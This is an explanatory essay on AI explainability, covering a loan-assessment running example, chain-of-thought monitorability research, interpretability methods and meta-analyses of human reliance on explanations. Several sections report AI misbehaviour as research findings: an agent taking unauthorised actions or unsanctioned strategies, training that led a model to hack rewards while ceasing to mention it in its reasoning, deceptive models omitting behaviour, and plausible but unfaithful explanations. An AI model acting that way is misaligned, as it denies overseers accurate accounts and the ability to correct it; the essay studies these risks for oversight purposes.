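Each item in brackets is 1 if true and 0 if false, and a patient who scores 2 or more goes to the specialist. Troponin is a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. A patient over 65 with an abnormal ECG scores 1.5 while the blood test is pending. When the test shows raised troponin, the nurse changes one field and the score becomes 2.5. If the doctor asks why, the nurse can reply that the ECG was abnormal and the troponin was raised, and the doctor can check the sum.

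Doshi-Velez and Kim propose two tests of whether a person has understood a model, both more demanding than satisfaction surveys. In forward simulation, the person uses an explanation and an input to predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person says what change to the input would produce a different output. The nurse could pass both tests with mental arithmetic.

### A free-text answer

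Now suppose the loan officer gives all forty pages to a language model and asks for a summary and a recommendation. The model writes three paragraphs stating that the applicant has a steady income, missed two card payments in the spring and has high debts for her salary, and it recommends refusing the loan.

A ranking of inputs helps little here, because the input is thousands of words, most of which mean little on their own, and the output is a dozen separate claims and a judgement. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier survey's list of ways to explain a single answer. The list still includes feature attribution, along with the model's own explanation in words, its step-by-step reasoning, and grounding the answer in data. A common form of grounding is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages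 and the model then writes its answer from them. The answer can then cite a page for each claim, so the loan officer can open the April statement and look for the missed payment.

The loan officer now asks only whether the applicant missed two payments, not what caused the model to write that she did. *Triadic Fusion of Cognitive, Functional, and Causal Dimensions for Explainable LLMs* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2025) calls an explanation truthful if it agrees with the source material or the facts, and treats this as separate from being faithful to the model's reasoning. A model might miscount the missed payments as four, recommend refusal for that reason and report the reason accurately. The explanation would be faithful but untruthful, and checking a page reference would expose the error. Another model might describe the payments correctly even though the applicant's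 address decided its recommendation. Every page reference would then be accurate, but none would tell the loan officer about the role of the address.

The loan officer can't check the recommendation against page references either, because no document in the file states whether the applicant should get the loan. The officer can ask the model for its reasons, and it will give fluent ones. Lakkaraju calls language models "deceptively explainable". In her account, doctors found a model's explanations convincing because it named the factors they would have used themselves, but changing the values of those factors did not change the output. Her account shows that this failure happens, but she gives no figures on how often. She suggests it happens because companies train these models on human preferences and on documents such as medical literature, from which a model can learn what reasons a doctor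 would give. Such training rewards plausible explanations whether or not they are faithful.

The loan officer could try the same test by deleting the missed payments from the file and asking again. If the recommendation changes, the payments mattered. If it stays the same, they may still have mattered, because the debts alone might have been enough for a refusal. To find out, the officer would have to remove each reason separately and then both together. A language model can answer the same question differently, so the officer would also have to repeat each version several times, and hardly anyone will do all that for an ordinary loan.

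Pafla and colleagues make a related complaint using a second version of their clinic example, in which a chatbot replaces the formula. The doctor asks what would happen if only the troponin result changed, and the chatbot replies that it depends on the overall picture. The conversation is invented, and a better model might give a definite answer. But that answer would only be more text, and nothing in the software would make the chatbot's next recommendation follow it. The formula, by contrast, uses the weight it states for troponin when it calculates a recommendation.

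### An agent's task of many steps

Suppose instead that the bank gives the file to an agent and tells it to process the application. The agent emails the employer, orders a credit report, works out the applicant's income from her bank statements, enters a decision and drafts the letter. It may take a hundred actions, and many of the things that could go wrong would not be visible in the decision.

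*Technical primer* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists mistakes, attempts at unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies among the things monitoring should detect. In the credit file, a mistake would be counting a $3,000 gift from the applicant's brother as salary, which would raise her apparent income by $250 a month. An unauthorised action would be ordering a credit report on the brother, who hasn't applied for anything. An unsanctioned strategy is harder to spot. If the bank has told the agent to clear a backlog, the agent might start marking applications as withdrawn whenever an applicant fails to reply within a day. It may have permission for each step even though nobody approved the plan. As in the cholesterol example, the measurable goal leaves out part of what people wanted.

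To explain work like this, the bank needs a record of what the agent planned, did and had authority to do. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides oversight into auditing models before deployment, monitoring them during use and investigating incidents afterwards. A short alert is better than a full history for a person monitoring the agent, who may have seconds to stop an email. An investigator will want the full history and may have weeks to study it.

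Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues suggest that auditors and regulators need log trails, counterfactual reasoning and justifications that someone else can reproduce. An agent's work is hard to reproduce because, if the bank runs the agent again a month later, the credit report will have changed and the employer will have replied. The bank has to keep a copy of everything the agent saw as well as a list of what it did. A US bank can't simply take the format for this record from official guidance on models, which leaves out generative AI.

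Records of actions have a big advantage over the explanations discussed so far because the agent doesn't have to write them. The bank's own systems can log every email, database query and payment, so the log doesn't depend on the model's account of itself. The bank can also store the agent's permissions as rules, such as allowing it to order credit reports only on applicants, and have software block or flag any action that breaks them. But a log of actions rarely shows the reasons for them. It would show that the agent opened the bank statements and then entered a monthly income of $4,250, but not that it had mistaken a gift for salary.

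### Is the chain of thought a true account?

The obvious place to look for the reason is the chain of thought, the reasoning a language model writes before its answer. An agent may write such text before many of its actions, and the mistake about the gift might be there in plain English. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), whose contributors include researchers from several leading AI companies, calls monitorability a "new and fragile opportunity" for safety. A chain of thought is monitorable to the extent that a reader can tell from it what the model is doing. This is a weaker requirement than faithfulness, because the text can leave out most of the process and still reveal the one thing the reader is looking for.

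Developers can train models to write more informative reasoning. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a high value of

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

where C is the chain of thought, Y is the model's output and H measures uncertainty. The quantity I, called mutual information, is the amount by which reading the chain of thought reduces a reader's uncertainty about the output. It is zero if the text gives no clue to what the model will do. The researchers tried the method on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, one through training that compressed it, one through training against a monitor and one through fine-tuning on synthetic documents. Monitorability improved in all three. In models with no such damage, the training made it easier for monitors to predict unsafe responses.

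The reward doesn't guarantee faithfulness. A chain of thought that ends with "so I will refuse" predicts a refusal perfectly, whatever the model's reason for refusing. Bakker and Anwar also found that the reasoning became more relevant to the final answer, which is encouraging, but relevant reasoning can still omit the applicant's address.

Ordinary progress in AI seems to have the opposite effect. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang, Low and colleagues studied two abilities that could make reasoning text less useful to a reader. One is solving problems without writing any reasoning. A model that can work out an applicant's income this way may never write down the step where it went wrong. The other, controllability, is the ability to shape the reasoning text on request, which a model could use to leave something out.

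Wang and colleagues found that unwritten reasoning improves as a model's perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and developers work hard to reduce it. Some changes to the network's architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is scored on its attempts, can increase controllability, and so can training on text that other models wrote. Wang and colleagues expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent, but they call their two measures imperfect. A model that can leave something out of its reasoning also won't necessarily do so.

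draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathers further evidence that models with lower perplexity do better without written reasoning, and urges all the leading companies to publish the relationship for their own models. If the pattern holds, a bank that upgrades to a better model may get a less complete account of the model's work, even though nobody intended to hide anything.

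An experiment at Google shows that training can also teach a model to stop mentioning reward hacking, in which it earns a high training score by some trick the developers didn't want. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the experiment from the safety card for Google's model Gemini 4 Argon. Google analysed a small training run, not part of any production model, in which the training process put direct pressure on the reasoning text. Over the run, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words related to hacking became 61% less frequent. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

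Google also examined a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The pressure on the text therefore probably caused the drop in mentions. The percentages come from one small run and may not apply to other models. Even at the end of that run, a reader would have found nearly two in three hacks mentioned in the reasoning.

*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that a model's reasoning text can also become less informative when the training reward doesn't match what the developers want. This complicates the incompleteness argument, which holds that people want explanations because they can't fully specify their goals. The explanation may be worst when the goal is badly specified, which is when people need it most.

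Findings on how well models can control their reasoning text have changed within a year. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models had surprisingly little control. Larger models had somewhat more, but control fell quickly with longer reasoning and with more training after the initial stage. By November, Wang and colleagues had found that training after the initial stage can increase control. A bank that relied on the March result would have needed to reconsider within eight months.

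Much of this work builds on tests that Guan, Wang and colleagues proposed in *Monitoring Monitorability* in December 2025. An intervention test changes something in the model's situation that should alter its behaviour, and checks whether a reader of the reasoning can tell that the change was responsible. For example, a researcher might add a note to the credit file saying that the branch manager dislikes self-employed applicants, and see whether the reasoning mentions the note when the recommendation changes. A process test checks whether the reasoning reveals which method the model used to reach its answer. An outcome-property test checks whether a reader can tell from the reasoning that the output has a particular property, such as a hidden flaw. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, OpenAI's summary of this research, reports that monitoring the reasoning could be far more effective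 than monitoring actions and outputs alone, and that longer reasoning tended to reveal more. The chain of thought is therefore useful evidence, but a chain of thought that did not mention the branch manager's note would not prove that the note had no effect.

The loan officer may not get to read the model's original reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of the controls that AI companies offer their customers, found that in May OpenAI provided summaries of its models' reasoning but not the original text. Anthropic could provide the text or a summary written by a model, but some of its newest models returned neither by default. A bank that files these summaries as its record of why the agent acted is keeping a model's description of the reasoning text, and that text may itself be inaccurate. More generally, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that several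 properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

### What can the model's internals tell a user?

Researchers can examine the network directly instead of relying on the model's own words. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out which parts of a network work together to produce its behaviour, and companies such as Goodfire have built products on it. Pafla and colleagues use Anthropic's research on its model Claude 3.5 as their case study. Anthropic's researchers gave the model the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" and found evidence that it first identified the state as Texas and then produced the capital, Austin.

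To find an intermediate step in a model's computation, researchers built a substitute for parts of the network out of features that people can interpret more easily. They graphed the active features and how these influenced one another, removed the unimportant links, and tested the rest by disturbing features and checking the effect. For a short question, this can be better evidence that the model took the step than a sentence in its output saying so.

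The method has severe limits for explaining a loan decision. The researchers reported that it gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that it struggled with long prompts and extended reasoning. A forty-page credit file is a long prompt, and an agent's work requires a lot of extended reasoning. The graphs also left out the model's attention mechanism, which controls how it combines information from different parts of the text, and contained large "error nodes" for activity that the substitute failed to reproduce. Later tools may do better, but on these results a developer could use the method to investigate a suspicious pattern, while a loan officer could not rely on it to explain a particular refusal.

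More fundamentally, Pafla and colleagues object that some of the concepts in the graph may come from the researchers who studied the model, because they had to group features by hand and give the groups names such as "Texas". If people find in a system the same categories they brought to it, the finding may reveal little about the system. The disturbance tests partly answer this, because a group with the wrong name should fail to have the predicted effect, but they don't show that the name captures everything the group represents. A researcher can revise the label "Texas" later, but an applicant who learned that a feature called "financial instability" had led to her refusal would have to trust whoever chose the name.

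### A result beyond the user's expertise

In all these cases, the person receiving the explanation knows the subject. The loan officer understands lending and could in principle have done the agent's work. A list of inputs or a log of actions won't help much when a model produces something no available person could have, such as a chess move that puzzles grandmasters. The user first has to learn the ideas behind the result.

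Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) argue in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* that language models should teach those ideas. In "agentic interpretability", a model takes the initiative in helping a person understand it during a conversation. It works out what the person knows and where they are confused, and uses this to choose what to explain next. The person in turn comes to understand the model better. Without this knowledge of the user, Kim and colleagues write, a model has to guess what they need and may compensate with very long explanations.

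Kim and colleagues' main example builds on research on AlphaZero, a program that plays chess far better than any human. Schut and colleagues extracted chess concepts from it and taught them to four leading grandmasters, who became better at solving positions that illustrated the concepts. Kim and colleagues imagine a version of AlphaZero built on a language model that could talk with a player. It might find that the player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play, introduce a new concept under an invented name, and set puzzles slightly too hard for the player to solve alone. The psychologist Lev Vygotsky held that people learn most from such tasks. Kim and colleagues also suggest training a model on the whole history of an AI project, including its failed experiments, so that it could point out patterns the developers had overlooked.

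Most research treats explanation as a means to something else, such as finding errors. Kim and colleagues also value human understanding for its own sake, because they fear that people will otherwise fall further behind the systems they use. They think this work should start soon, while models are mostly cooperative and most of their knowledge is not yet superhuman.

The proposal depends heavily on that cooperation. Kim and colleagues concede that a deceptive model could leave out important behaviour, and that methods which inspect the internals may be better for high-stakes safety work. They suggest combining the two in what they call "open-model surgery", where researchers alter parts of the network while asking the model to explain what has changed. A deceptive model would then have to keep its explanations consistent with evidence the researchers could see. The idea is reasonable for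 an experiment, but they don't report having tried it, and a highly capable model might not find the deception difficult.

Another objection is that a conversation leaves nothing for other people to examine. Two loan officers could question the same model and come away with different impressions, whereas a list of feature attributions is the same for everyone. Kim and colleagues would have the model write a summary at the end, like the minutes of a meeting. Evaluation is harder because the person's replies shape the explanation, so researchers can't easily repeat an experiment or compare two methods under the same conditions. Other language models can stand in for the human to some extent, but Kim and colleagues still want evidence that people do better at a real task, for example by fixing a faulty model faster.

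Chess suits such teaching unusually well. A concept that helps players solve positions is useful whatever they think of the lesson, and AlphaZero learned to win games, not to please people. If Lakkaraju is right about how companies train language models, a language model might instead teach whatever its student finds convincing. Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty (2023), in *Using Learning Theories to Evolve Human-Centered XAI*, warn that explanations can make people feel they understand without really learning, and that explanations which help people learn don't always satisfy them. They also cite research in which people learned more by producing explanations than by receiving them. A fair test of a teaching model would therefore have students solve new problems without its help. Many subjects, though, lack a test as clear as solving chess positions for whether a new concept is any good.

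### Explanation as the means to check and repair

Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty doubt that users always need an account of the algorithm. It may be enough to tell users the model's limits and let them test its outputs by changing the inputs. Pafla and colleagues go further and would call a system explainable only if it gives people dependable ways to probe its behaviour, coordinate with one another and fix what goes wrong. Neither fluent reasons nor access to the internals would be enough on its own.

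They illustrate this with another invented clinic, where patients take numbered tickets and an AI system decides the order. The screen calls 7, then 9, then 31, and people begin to argue. The system displays "Triage override applied" and lists the factors behind its decision, but people keep arguing. Then a clerk announces that there has been a bus accident, that the next two calls will also be emergencies, and that ticket order will resume after that. She points to a banner that will show when an emergency takes priority and which ticket comes next. People sit down again. The clerk hasn't explained the system's calculations, but the patients now know what to expect and what to do if their symptoms get worse.

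It is a good account of what the patients needed, but the clerk's announcement would have calmed the room just as well if there had been no bus accident and the system had malfunctioned. An explanation can restore order by being plausible, so someone still has to be able to check whether it is true. Pafla and colleagues ask for ways to check a system and hold it to account. A banner announcing each override would help, but it wouldn't show whether the patients who were moved up the queue were the sickest.

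Pafla and colleagues aim their criticism mainly at open-ended chatbots, and accept that a large model could meet their standard if it exposed its intermediate results for people to edit. The bank could have its agent fill in a worksheet listing every deposit it counted as income, instead of presenting a finished decision. A fixed formula could then turn the worksheet into a score. The loan officer would see the $3,000 from the applicant's brother, reclassify it as a gift and watch the score change, without anyone needing to know why the language model had made the mistake.

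The worksheet would not reveal everything. If the model interpreted ambiguous deposits more generously for applicants from richer districts, each entry might look defensible to a loan officer who sees one file at a time, and the bank would have to compare many files to find the pattern. Checking also requires someone who can recognise an error. The loan officer can correct the entry for the gift because they know what a salary is, but a club player doesn't know enough about chess to correct AlphaZero. When a result is beyond the knowledge of the people checking it, they need either an independent test, such as a proof checker, or the kind of teaching that Kim and colleagues propose.

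## Do explanations help people make better decisions with AI?

If a loan officer already has an AI system's recommendation, adding an explanation usually makes the decision only slightly more accurate. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled experiments with 7,706 participants and found an average improvement of less than a tenth of a standard deviation. That average includes some explanations that help considerably and others that do harm by making bad advice more convincing.

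### Satisfaction, trust, understanding and accuracy

A bank that introduces explanations could judge them by four outcomes. Satisfaction is whether the loan officers like them. Trust is whether the officers feel they can rely on the system. Understanding is whether they can predict what the model will do, which Doshi-Velez and Kim's simulation tests measure. Decision accuracy is how often the officers decide correctly with the system's help. High satisfaction and trust ratings don't show that decisions have improved, but a bank may treat them as if they do because surveys are cheap to run.

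*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) tested this by showing 50 people a language model's reasoning in six formats, sometimes with a deliberate error in one step. The most popular format, which 26% of participants chose as their overall favourite, had the model write a plan and then carry it out. Participants identified the faulty step 57% of the time in this format, compared with 95.5% in a plain step-by-step account. They also raised fewer false alarms about correct reasoning with the plain account (7.7% against 19.2%). Another format, which splits the problem into smaller ones, got the most votes for supporting critical evaluation but also produced the most false alarms. The study was small and used only nine problems with errors, but the gap in performance between the most popular format and the plain account is large.

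Trust also differs from reliance, which is what people do with the advice. Reliance is usually considered appropriate when a person follows correct recommendations and overrules wrong ones. Suppose loan officers review 100 old loans whose outcomes are known to the bank but not to them. The system's recommendation is correct for 70 of the loans. The table gives invented results before and after the bank adds explanations.

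| Recommendation | Loan officer | Name | Loans, without explanations | Loans, with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Follows it | Appropriate reliance | 56 | 63 |
| Right | Overrules it | Underreliance | 14 | 7 |
| Wrong | Follows it | Overreliance | 12 | 24 |
| Wrong | Overrules it | Appropriate reliance | 18 | 6 |

The officers' average trust rating rises from 4 to 5.5 on a seven-point scale, and they follow 87 recommendations instead of 68. But they make 69 correct decisions instead of 74, when accepting every recommendation would have given them 70.

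In general, for a choice between two options,

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × r

where p is the share of recommendations that are right, a is the share of right recommendations that the officer follows, and r is the share of wrong ones that the officer overrules. In the example, the explanations raise a from 0.8 to 0.9 and cut r from 0.6 to 0.2. If the system had been right for 90 loans and the officers had reacted in the same way, their accuracy would have risen from 78% to 83%. An explanation that merely makes people more compliant will therefore look helpful if the system is good enough, even though the officers would have scored 90% by always agreeing with it.

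Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object to the usual definition of appropriate reliance because it depends on hindsight. Suppose a system recommends approving two identical loan applications, an officer approves both, and one applicant repays while the other defaults. Under the usual definition, the officer relied on the system appropriately in the first case and inappropriately in the second. Fok and Weld would instead call reliance appropriate when the officer follows whichever is more likely to be right given what is known at the time, the system or their own judgement. They prefer to judge a person and an AI system together by complementary performance, which means that the two do better together than either would alone.

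### What the pooled evidence shows

Haag found that people given AI advice with explanations outperformed people with no help, but that nearly all the benefit came from the advice. The advantage over no help was 0.52, measured as Hedges' g, which researchers usually use when they combine experiments. It is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person with explained advice would outscore a random person with no help about 64% of the time. Compared with people who had the same kind of advice without an explanation, the advantage was only 0.09, which corresponds to about 53%.

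Even 0.09 may be too high. The figure was 0.05, statistically indistinguishable from zero, in the studies with the lowest risk of bias, and 0.28 in those with the highest. The type of explanation made no significant difference. The figure was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for explanations that show similar past cases, and −0.02 for counterfactuals. Haag's analysis covers only tasks with right and wrong answers and measures accuracy during the task, so it would miss any benefit from faster decisions or from what people learn over months of use.

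Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers generative AI, using a team of AI agents to find new experiments and update the results automatically. In the October 2026 run, which drew on 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). But in the 54 experiments that allowed the comparison, they did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023, mostly with non-generative AI, and also found that the combination did worse than the better performer (g = −0.23).

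The two reviews differ on explanations. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations from the AI system made no significant difference, and suggested that researchers turn to other questions. In the 2026 review, explanations were associated with larger gains over unaided people. This is encouraging for language models, but the evidence is weak. The review compares different experiments, and those with explanations may also have had better models or easier tasks. It also compares people who got advice with an explanation to people who got no advice, so it can't show how much the explanation added. Haag's comparison of advice with and without explanations measures this more directly.

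Both reviews show that it matters whether the person or the AI is better at the task. The 2024 review describes an experiment in which people and an AI system tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55% of the time, the system 73%, and the two together 69%. When the same researchers used photographs of birds, people scored 81%, the system 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the machine. If so, a bank would get the most from its experienced loan officers by giving them a model slightly worse than they are.

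### Explanations written by language models

Language models explain their answers without being asked. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment on what happens when the explanation is left out. In it, 308 American adults answered factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each participant saw eight answers from an invented AI system called Theta. Half were wrong, but the researchers did not tell participants this. Some answers came with a paragraph of explanation, some with links to three sources, some with both and some with neither. The last column below averages participants' accuracy over Theta's right and wrong answers.

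| What came with the answer | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Participants' overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people more likely to follow Theta whether it was right or wrong. Overall accuracy still rose a little, because explanations raised accuracy by 11 points when Theta was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when Theta was wrong. With effects of that size, explanations would have lowered overall accuracy if Theta had been right less than about 30% of the time. Sources, by contrast, made people more likely to follow right answers and less likely to follow wrong ones, but adding an explanation to the sources undid most of the reduction in following wrong answers.

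The scores are low partly because the researchers used only questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong. Even so, participants followed 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83.3% of those whose explanations were wrong but consistent. One of the three self-contradictory explanations, about Brazil, answered "yes" and then gave population figures that put the country's share at about half.

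Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that the effect of an explanation depends heavily on the task. They first gave 27 people visual puzzles in which they had to work out which shape completes a pattern. Participants answered alone, then saw the AI system's answer, and then saw an explanation, which was either a written rationale or a heatmap of the image. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer and was about the same, at 48.8%, after they saw the explanation. Their confidence stayed flat after the answer but rose after the explanation. In a second experiment, with 100 people and similar puzzles, written rationales, heatmaps and probabilities produced no significant improvement over the answer alone.

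The third experiment used questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, which require following a verbal argument. Cohen and colleagues chose questions so that the AI system was right on 60% of them. Participants who saw only its answers scored 48.5%, less than the 60% they would have scored by copying them. Those who also saw its explanations scored 72.5%. They followed more of the right answers (89.2% against 62.5%) and corrected more of the wrong ones (47.5% against 27.5%). Each group had only 20 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but it is far larger than Haag's average.

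People who read a model's reasoning do not necessarily check it. According to *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people's trust in a chain of thought depended mainly on whether they agreed with its conclusion, and those who agreed more noticed fewer errors in the reasoning. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026) cites research in which highlighting parts of the reasoning helped people recognise correct answers but also made incorrect ones more persuasive.

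### Earlier experiments on persuasion and belief

Researchers had seen the same problem before language models became common. Early studies had found that explanations improved decisions, but only where the AI system was more accurate than both the people and the team. In that situation, as the loan example shows, people can improve just by accepting the AI's advice more often. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, therefore used a system about as accurate as the participants, on three datasets. People with AI advice were more accurate than either the people or the AI alone, but explanations did not increase that gain. They made people more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was right.

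One response is to make people think before they see the advice, for example by asking for their own answer first. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos found that it can reduce overreliance. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) cites another finding from their work, that people with little inclination for effortful thinking (a low "need for cognition") are more prone to overreliance. Fok and Weld note that cognitive forcing can also make decisions slower, more tiring and less pleasant. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes experiments in which withholding a language model's direct answer, or marking uncertain words in its output, reduced overreliance but often took more time and did not reliably improve appropriate reliance.

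Thinking first may also lead people to rely on AI too little instead of too much. Cohen and colleagues told participants in their first puzzle experiment that the AI system had been right about 76% of the time. Participants still scored less than 50% after seeing its answers, because they often kept their own. With each extra point of confidence in their first answer, on a five-point scale, their odds of switching to a conflicting answer from the system fell by 42%.

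Explanations can also change what people believe about the world, and the change can persist after the advice stops. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023), in *Expl(AI)ned*, had 607 laypeople play an investment game that resembles lending. For each borrower, participants saw ten traits, such as patience and competitiveness, and chose whether to keep 10 units of money or invest them. Investing yielded 20 units if the borrower repaid and nothing otherwise. Participants first made ten decisions alone, then twenty with an AI system's predictions, which for some of them came with LIME explanations. Finally, they faced the original ten borrowers again without any help and without being told that they were the same people.

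While the explanations were on the screen, participants weighed the traits more like the model did. The weight they put on competitiveness more than tripled, and the weight on agreeableness, which they had considered most important but the model hardly used, fell by 45%. They also gave the prediction 27% less weight than people who saw it without an explanation, so explanations do not always make people more compliant. In the final round, participants who had seen explanations had changed their views of the traits, while those who had seen only predictions weighed them much as they had at the start.

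A second study tested whether such changes also occur in experts by asking 153 German property experts to estimate the asking prices of real apartments. Across the two studies, Bauer and colleagues found that people more readily accepted the parts of an explanation that fitted their existing beliefs, so misconceptions could survive or even grow. The new beliefs also affected related decisions. A loan officer, for example, could carry a model's bias about self-employed people into cases that the model doesn't assess. An experiment that measures accuracy only while the explanation is on the screen will miss these effects on other decisions.

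### The verification argument

Fok and Weld propose that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer, which in practice means checking it with less effort than working it out from scratch. In their view, most explanations fail to produce complementary performance because they don't make this possible.

Their main example is a maze. An AI system reports that the maze can be solved, and a person must decide whether to believe it. Without an explanation, the person has to trust the system blindly or solve the maze themselves. If the system draws the route, the person can follow it and check whether it crosses a wall. Computer science has many problems of this kind, where finding a solution may take exponentially long but checking a proposed one is quick.

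Even a poor AI system can be useful if its explanations let people check its answers. Fok and Weld imagine an image-sorting task at which Avery is right 80% of the time, Blake 50%, and the AI system only 10%. If the explanations let both people see at once whether the system is right, they can accept its right answers and do the rest themselves. Avery's accuracy becomes 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%, and Blake's becomes 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%. If the explanations merely persuaded them to accept the system's answers, both would do much worse than they do alone, because 90% of those answers are wrong.

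Most of the explanations that researchers have tested describe how a model reached its answer rather than helping the user check it. If a model classifies a film review as positive and highlights the phrases that led it to do so, the reader still has to read the whole review to know whether the critic liked the film. Fok and Weld conclude that for a single decision, whether an explanation is faithful to the model's reasoning matters much less than whether it lets the user verify the answer. A user can check a route drawn through a maze, for example, even if the system found it by some other method and drew it afterwards. They accept that faithful explanations may be valuable for other purposes, such as debugging or auditing a model.

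Fok and Weld support their argument with a table of 29 experiments. In 21, including a lending task that used feature importance, people with explanations did not outperform the better of the person and the system working alone. In three, including two by Bansal and colleagues, they did, but so did people who had only the recommendation and a confidence score. In the remaining five, including the maze task and trivia questions, the explanations seem to have been the reason people did better. Fok and Weld judge that the explanations in all five let people verify the recommendation.

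Nobody can verify a prediction that a loan applicant will default, because it concerns the future and depends partly on luck. But a loan officer can verify many of the facts behind the prediction, such as the missed card payments and the gift from the applicant's brother, without solving the harder problem of whether to lend.

### What separates success from failure

The newer results partly support the argument. The LSAT explanations worked, plausibly because a reader can check each step of a verbal argument against the question. The sources in the Theta experiment also made answers easier to check, and they were the only addition that reduced overreliance.

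However, Fok and Weld classified the experiments after the results were known, and their classification is debatable. They put the logical reasoning task of Bansal and colleagues among those whose explanations did not allow verification. Cohen and colleagues reused expert explanations from that study on LSAT questions, and participants who saw them scored 55.5%, compared with 72.5% for those who saw the language model's explanations. So even within one kind of task, whether people can verify an answer may depend on the wording of the explanation. The visual puzzles are also a problem for the theory, because people should be able to check a written rule for completing a pattern against the picture, yet the rule did not help. Perhaps translating words into shapes takes as much effort as solving the puzzle, but nobody measured that. To test the theory properly, researchers would have to time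 people checking an answer with and without the explanation, then use those times to predict which explanations will work.

An easy way to check an answer also helps only the people who use it. In the Theta experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. Those who did spent about twice as long on the question (2.1 minutes instead of 1.1). When Theta was wrong, they were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but ignored them. The researchers did not assign people to open sources, so more careful people may have been more likely both to open them and to answer correctly. Most of those who opened a source for a wrong answer still accepted the answer, although the sources were generally accurate. Verifiability therefore seems to be necessary for the biggest gains, but not sufficient.

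Checking also takes enough expertise to recognise an error, such as the gift entered as salary. But an explanation can reinforce what experts already believe, so their expertise helps only when the explanation gives them something to test.

The content of an explanation may matter more than its type. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes earlier experiments by Chen and colleagues in which people classified cases with an AI system's help. Highlighting the important features did not improve overall accuracy on either a table of personal data or a set of texts, but showing similar past examples improved it on both. Such examples give people evidence about the answer as well as about the model. For instance, a loan officer who sees that two near-identical applicants repaid learns something about lending. Haag's average for this type of explanation is close to zero, though, so examples do not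 reliably help. They have to be relevant to the decision, and the officer has to be able to tell whether they are.

### Are the experiments a fair test?

Much of this evidence comes from people who have no professional stake in the task and spend a few minutes on questions that somebody else chose. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge in their 2024 review that laboratory tasks may not represent how organisations use AI. Researchers also often fix the AI system's accuracy at 50% or 60% so that there are enough errors to study, though a bank would never deploy such a system. Eight or ten questions are also too few for participants to learn where a model tends to fail, as a loan officer could after using it for a year.

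Some evidence suggests that the choice of participants matters. In *AutoAnalysis*, people recruited through online piecework sites gained less from AI than other participants. That finding is exploratory, and the 2024 review found no significant difference between types of participant. Experiments with property experts, like the one by Bauer and colleagues, are a better guide to professional work, but few exist.

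A related objection is that many studies draw conclusions about decisions from a proxy task, in which participants predict what a model will say. This task measures understanding. In 2020 Buçinca and others warned that such tasks, along with subjective ratings, can mislead researchers about how well an explainable system works. The objection doesn't account for Haag's result, because Haag left out studies in which people only predicted the model's output. It is a stronger objection to the literature that reports benefits, because many claims that explanations help users have never been tested in a way that could have refuted them. Of the 444 papers that Haag read in full, he excluded 101 because they did not report how well people performed the task, and another 82 because they had no suitable control group.

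Laboratory studies can isolate the effect of an explanation, because researchers can give two groups the same advice and change only the explanation. In a working bank, a new explanation tool usually arrives with a new model, new training and new managers. Replacing the human participants with AI would make studies cheaper, and *Beyond Proxy Metrics* tests whether models that handle both text and images can stand in for people. On one of its two reliance tasks, the models were so accurate without help that advice could improve their answers very little, so they were poor substitutes for people who need advice.

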